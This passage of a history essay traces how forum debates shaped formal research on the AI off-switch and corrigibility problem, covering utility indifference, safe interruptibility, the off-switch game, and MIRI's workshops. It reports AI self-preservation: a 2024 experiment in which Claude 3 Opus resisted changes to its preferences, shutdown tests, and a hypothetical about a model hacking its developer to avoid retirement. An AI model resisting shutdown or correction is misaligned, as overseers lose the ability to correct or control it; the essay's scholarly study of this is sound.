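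The timeline is a poor measure of how often people reinvent ideas, though, because Muehlhauser filed old works under new names. He listed a 1947 story about overprotective robots under "perverse instantiation" and a 1977 novel about a program that fakes its own death under "the treacherous turn". Both terms come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which was still unpublished. Such labels make it seem that earlier writers stated the later idea in full. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* similarly reads Wiener as suggesting that capable machines may question human control and try to reverse it. But when Wiener wrote about turning a machine off, he worried that people would understand the danger too late.

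The timeline also has no entries after 1993, so it leaves out the years when people argued online about AI boxes and Friendly AI. One LessWrong user posted a comment under it only to have something to link to when citing the book "Bostrom, forthcoming", but the academic papers on off switches rarely cited LessWrong.

### What the papers cite

The reference lists of three central papers give very little sign of the forums.

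| Paper by | References | Writings on AI risk or off switches | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | 8 | Omohundro, Yudkowsky, two works by Bostrom, Armstrong's workshop paper | None |
| Orseau and Armstrong | 20 | Omohundro, Bostrom, Armstrong, *Corrigibility* | One, in a footnote but not in the list |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | 13 | Turing, Omohundro, Russell's magazine article, a press interview, a public debate, two earlier off-switch papers | None |

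Omohundro's paper on AI drives is the only work on all three lists. *Corrigibility* cites Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapter but none of his years of forum posts. The rest of its list is the 1944 book in which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out expected utility theory, Lewis's article on decision theory, and the experiment with the accidental radio. Someone who read only this list could reasonably conclude that the shutdown problem came from philosophy and game theory.

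The history of utility indifference is especially hard to trace through citations. Soares and colleagues credit the technique to Armstrong's then-forthcoming workshop paper. The references from there lead to Armstrong's 2010 report but never to the LessWrong thread about it.

Orseau and Armstrong also make the idea's origin harder to trace. Their reference list gives the title of Armstrong's 2010 report, "Utility indifference", with the date and venue of his 2015 workshop paper, and they describe the 2015 work as a "first stab at this problem". The mistake doesn't affect their mathematics, but it dates Armstrong's own idea five years too late.

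Academic convention explains these gaps better than any wish to hide the forums. Armstrong's workshop paper credited a LessWrong post, in a footnote, for the rule about expected evidence, and everyone in the field must have known where Yudkowsky wrote. Convention can produce odd results, however. Orseau and Armstrong's reference list includes a paper about a program that learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing. That paper came from SIGBOVIK, a joke conference, but unlike the serious forum post, it had proceedings and page numbers.

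Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are the most open about drawing on informal argument. They place their work in "150-plus years of debate" and present the off-switch game as a way to examine arguments that people had so far made mostly in words. They cite a September 2015 interview with Facebook's AI expert, presumably LeCun, for the view that an AI won't resist unless someone programs it to preserve itself. In a footnote, they also cite a June 2015 debate at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. These citations document that public argument influenced a formal model, but that argument took place in the press and on a stage.

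### People, funders and venues

Shared authorship is better evidence. Armstrong wrote the 2010 LessWrong post and report, co-wrote *Corrigibility*, and listed both the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI as affiliations on the interruptibility paper. In 2016 the Future of Humanity Institute announced that paper as a collaboration with DeepMind and described Armstrong as its Alexander Tamas Fellow. Its acknowledgements include Tamas and people at all three organisations.

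The venues also became more prominent. *Corrigibility*, which MIRI funded, appeared at a workshop. Orseau and Armstrong presented their work at a major machine-learning conference in 2016, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published theirs at IJCAI, a leading general AI conference, in 2017. Their funders included the US National Science Foundation and two organizations that support work on AI risk, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. The funding does not show which arguments the researchers had read.

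Meanwhile, the forums became research venues. According to the EA Forum's page *AI Alignment Forum*, researchers had a dedicated Agent Foundations Forum from about 2015, which the Alignment Forum replaced in 2018. The page cites a 2015 text on the earlier site by LaVictoire, the MIRI mathematician who sought a grant with Russell. The new site was meant to let leading researchers discuss current ideas and newcomers join them.

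A 2016 Future of Life Institute newsletter lists the interruptibility paper under "Research updates", directly above the forum post "Two Problems with Causal-Counterfactual Utility Indifference". Judging by its title, the post takes up the suggestion in *Corrigibility* that counterfactual reasoning might stop an agent from managing the news. Influence therefore also ran from papers to forum posts, which a history that looks only for forum ideas in papers will miss.

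### Holtman's proof and the meaning of a word

A paper that clearly draws on earlier work may still use that work's terms differently. In 2021, this caused an argument on the Alignment Forum about the construction Holtman had published in 2019.

Holtman defined six properties, five taken directly from the 2015 list, and proved that his agent had all six under stated conditions. Much of the 35-page paper concerns those conditions, such as a universe that isn't hostile to the agent. But in the abstract, he promised a safety layer that adds corrigibility to "arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents".

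Yudkowsky, who hadn't read Holtman's paper, wrote that he would be very surprised if it fulfilled the claims in its abstract. Alexander Turner, who had read about six pages, agreed that these were big claims. He objected that Holtman called an agent corrigible after proving only that it had a formal property, which might match corrigible behaviour in certain situations. To avoid this confusion in his own work, Turner used "POWER" for a mathematically defined quantity and "power" for the ordinary idea.

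Turner also asked how an advanced agent would distinguish people pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Holtman answered that his agent stops in both cases. He didn't trust any learned detector to tell people from rocks in every emergency, so he accepted an occasional accidental shutdown. This is a sensible engineering choice, but Turner wanted a corrigible agent, which to him meant one that somehow knows its motives may be flawed beyond repair and defers to people for that reason.

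Holtman thought his critics expected mathematics to remove all risk. He explained that his model was a specification for building an agent, not a prediction of how future AI systems will behave. In 2019 he had assumed that readers would take "corrigibility" to mean the 2015 list, but he soon found that its meaning was "all over the place". For example, the requirements in Paul Christiano's 2017 post "Corrigibility" were about actively helping people and looked nothing like those for a shutdown button. Holtman called this "linguistic entropy" and began avoiding the word "corrigibility" in his technical papers.

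The 2015 paper gives both sides some support. Soares and colleagues wrote that they were "not yet sure what corrigible behavior entails" and offered their five requirements as a minimum. An agent must meet all five to be corrigible, but meeting them may not be enough. MIRI was similarly careful in 2016, describing indifference and interruptibility as attempts to formalise different pieces of an intuitive idea. Indifference deals with changes to an agent's goals, and interruptibility with changes to its policy.

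Holtman's proof could therefore be correct without solving Turner's problem. His abstract suggested a stronger result than his theorems supported, though the critics would have found the conditions it omitted if they had read on.

### What do failed workshops prove?

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with supplementary material online. Raemon (2025) posted extracts from this material on LessWrong in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. Raemon had worked on the website and remembered a sentence from an earlier draft, which gave MIRI's technical intuitions from trying to solve corrigibility as "the real reason" it was so confident that the problem is hard. The sentence was lost in editing, and Raemon thought the book itself should have included it.

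MIRI says it chose the shutdown problem because its researchers thought that an AI's tendency to protect its goals would be fairly easy to explain to outsiders, and they tried to "rally external research around that flag". They posed the problem in a slightly more general form, with a button that switches an AI from one utility function to another. MIRI ran workshops with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but reported that "nobody came up with a really good idea".

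MIRI now regrets presenting the off-switch problem as a choice between normal operation and shutdown, and would have preferred a name like "the preference-learning problem". It wanted to understand how an AI could take one more yes-or-no answer from people into account without manipulating the answer or removing the means of giving it. Outsiders saw the simple puzzles and concluded that MIRI expected AI to be simple and mathematical.

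MIRI's argument from the workshops is better than simply pointing out that they failed. If there were a natural design for an AI that accepts correction, a simple model should contain a simple version of it. Instead, fixing one fault in these models tends to create another, as when the reward for shutdown has to change after every setback. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, on the book's website, argues that such obstacles probably reflect "even messier obstacles" in real systems.

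MIRI also explains why a precise design would help people who can only train an AI by example. Someone who knows that 2 + 7 = 9 and 12 + 4 = 16, but has no general idea of addition, will struggle to choose the right training examples or to test what a system has learned.

How far should a failed workshop change anyone's mind? Suppose a workshop would fail 99% of the time if the problem is extremely hard and 90% of the time if it is only moderately hard. Someone who starts out thinking these equally likely should raise the chance that it is extremely hard to

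0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52%.

Ten independent failures would raise it to about 72%. But people who share an assumption may all fail for the same reason, and ten failed workshops would then be little more evidence than one. In an earlier discussion, *I'm sure Eliezer has written about this previously*, a participant recalled that people at Russell's centre at Berkeley had spent perhaps five hours in meetings on definitions of corrigibility "to no avail", but didn't consider this much evidence that the problem was difficult.

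Several commenters on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* thought the shared assumption came from von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory, which proves that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility when its preferences meet certain conditions, including completeness. Jan Kulveit called the theory a "dead-end" for the problem. He argued that it describes people, companies and language models poorly and ignores the computation that decisions require. Another commenter said that justifying MIRI's confidence would take something like twenty papers, each weakening the assumptions in a different way and showing which designs avoid the impossibility results.

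Defenders compared the theory to Newton's account of gravity, which remains useful despite its errors. One defender challenged the critics to describe a highly intelligent system that doesn't fit the theory and whose goals people can switch with a button. Someone offered Thornley's agent with incomplete preferences as an example. Another defender repeated Omohundro's old argument, suggesting that a sufficiently capable system may rewrite itself until nobody can exploit gaps in its preferences.

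The critics have the better case on this point. Thornley's theorems show the trouble extends beyond expected-utility maximisers, but his proposal shows it may not extend to every useful agent. In 2015, Soares and colleagues themselves wrote that a solution might mean "abandoning the utility maximization framework entirely", and they expected the eventual theory of corrigibility to look nothing like their model. The workshops support their modest 2015 conclusion more strongly than the confident one of 2025.

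### Indifference, invented again

One reader of Raemon's post tried to solve the puzzle, had an idea within seconds, and after a few minutes had found no flaw in it. Another forum member suggested comparing the idea with Armstrong's old papers. It turned out to be utility indifference, with a known adjustment to stop the agent from managing the news.

In the reader's example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If she presses it when Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10 to make up for the longer walk. He therefore has no reason to press the button himself or to stop Alice from pressing it.

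The reader thought this "fully solves the narrow problem" and wondered why the book treated it as open, but had also noticed that Bob won't spend even a second preparing for a change of destination. To see the drawback, suppose Bob sets out an hour before midnight. The direct route to the bridge takes 20 minutes, and one that also passes near the cathedral takes 21.

| Route | Pay if Alice never presses | Pay if she presses after ten minutes | Walk left to St Paul's after the press |
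|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | £40 | £20 + £20 = £40 | 30 minutes |
| Near both | £39 | £36 + £3 = £39 | 14 minutes |

Bob takes the direct route, although the other route would save Alice 16 minutes of waiting if she changed her mind. This is the failure in Theorem 6 of *Corrigibility*. The reader had removed the AI's incentive to control the button, as Armstrong did in 2010, but had not given the AI a reason to keep the button working.

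The episode also bears on Muehlhauser's question about independent discovery. Once someone has stated the problem clearly, a capable reader can reinvent the correction term in minutes, so the forums' larger contribution may have been stating the problem.

### When an old prediction counts

People in the field also cite its history as a record of successful predictions. The extracts that Raemon posted describe a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences, and say that well-informed people had expected such results since the 2000s. Palisade Research likewise cited Omohundro's paper when it announced its shutdown tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* discusses critics who suspected that researchers would have complained whether or not Claude resisted. The blog's author had answered one critic by linking to a 2015 wiki entry on corrigibility,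 but later called this "more of a point-winning exercise" than a persuasive argument.

A commenter quoted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* accused MIRI of counting only the evidence in its favor. The commenter argued that MIRI treats a model's resistance as confirmation, but replies that its principles apply only to superintelligence when someone finds a simpler cause, such as confusing instructions. The commenter quoted an older page, probably by Yudkowsky, that set a much lower threshold than superintelligence. According to that page, an AI would by default want to prevent its shutdown once it understood that it was a program running on a computer that people could switch off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to understand this, and the commenter asked whether anyone expected it to hack into Anthropic to avoid retirement.

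Another commenter answered that any reasonably capable model would predict that such an attempt would fail. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it means that a well-behaved model is no longer evidence against it. The old posts disprove the charge that people made the idea up afterwards. They count as successful forecasts only where the posters also specified which results would have proved the idea wrong.

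### How outsiders describe the field

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, study the people behind these arguments as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine how this community recruits and connects people through forums and career advice, forecasts AI progress, writes research papers and runs prize competitions. They argue that these four activities reinforce one another and combine moral convictions with claims to knowledge. In their introduction, they describe a hypothetical student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and then takes a job building language models.

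This helps explain how a small group could put its problems on the agendas of universities and companies. Ahmed and colleagues discuss forums mainly as a way to build a community, but forums seem to have played a larger role in the off-switch problem, since the readers of Armstrong's 2010 post also acted as its referees.

Belonging to such a community is also different from working towards its stated aim. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider a simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that this conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. Under this definition, an engineer designing an emergency stop for a factory's AI-controlled robots works on AI safety, even if they have never heard of LessWrong.

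Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual world outside universities escaped academia's drawbacks but may have lost some of its strengths. Independent checking should be one of those strengths. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. Because the sample was so small, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as about 28%, and Navaie did all the coding.

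The pilot covered experimental areas such as training from human feedback, where checking a result may require expensive models. By contrast, anyone who knows enough mathematics can check an off-switch theorem, and people often did. The Holtman dispute shows the limit of this advantage, because checking a proof does not settle whether its definitions capture what people wanted.

### Would the problem have arisen anyway?

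On a rival account, the forums deserve much less credit, because the formal off-switch problem is ordinary economics and decision theory applied to machines, and someone would have found it without fifteen years of online debate. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) offer some support for this in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*. They trace part of AI safety's style to mechanism design, the branch of game theory that creates incentives to lead people to a chosen outcome. They also describe a tendency to treat human concerns as uncertain quantities that a machine can learn. Gilbert worked at Russell's centre, so this is partly an insider's view.

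The off-switch game fits the rival account best. Its main theorem is an application of the value of information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the person and the robot to a company and its employee. Economists have long studied how a company can design wages so that an employee acts in its interest, and one of the works cited is a 1975 paper called "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". The main difference is that an employee has her own interests, whereas the robot goes wrong only because nobody can write down the right reward for every situation. Economists also study a close equivalent of that problem, contracts that can't cover every eventuality.

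The idea of safe interruptibility came through Armstrong's work on indifference, as "Safely Interruptible Agents" acknowledges. It could also have come from ordinary robotics. Q-learning already had the property that Orseau and Armstrong needed, and an engineer who kept carrying robots in from the rain might have noticed that the interruptions were affecting what the robots learned.

*Corrigibility* is harder to explain this way. An economist designing a wage contract has little reason to ask whether the employee will rewrite her own preferences or build a successor that ignores instructions. The paper's requirements on these two points come from years of argument about self-improving machines, and Tyler's essay on minions shows that forum users had discussed such successors before any formal paper did.

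The dates also count against the strongest version of the rival account, in which the formal tools alone led people to the question. Expected utility theory was available from 1944, Good's theorem from 1967 and the economics of misdirected rewards from 1975, but the first formula for an AI indifferent to its off switch appeared in 2010. Dean and colleagues describe another field, human-in-the-loop autonomy, which uses control theory to keep machines safe around people. Its researchers study how to predict human behaviour and guarantee that a system stays within safe limits, but not usually whether the machine has a reason to stop people from intervening.

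A defender of the rival account can reply that nobody needed a theory of off switches until AI looked capable of resisting shutdown. By 2015 the subject had reached magazines and public debates, and an economist or computer scientist would probably have modelled it within a few years even without the forums. This seems right, although the public debate owed something to *Superintelligence*, which drew on the forums. The forums probably affected when researchers took up the problem and which requirements they included, more than whether anyone studied it at all.

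Holtman suspected that the usual notation for conditional probability had also held back research on the correction term, because it made the method look like a way of updating beliefs. He preferred to compare what would happen if someone intervened to change the agent's situation, an approach borrowed from the study of causation.
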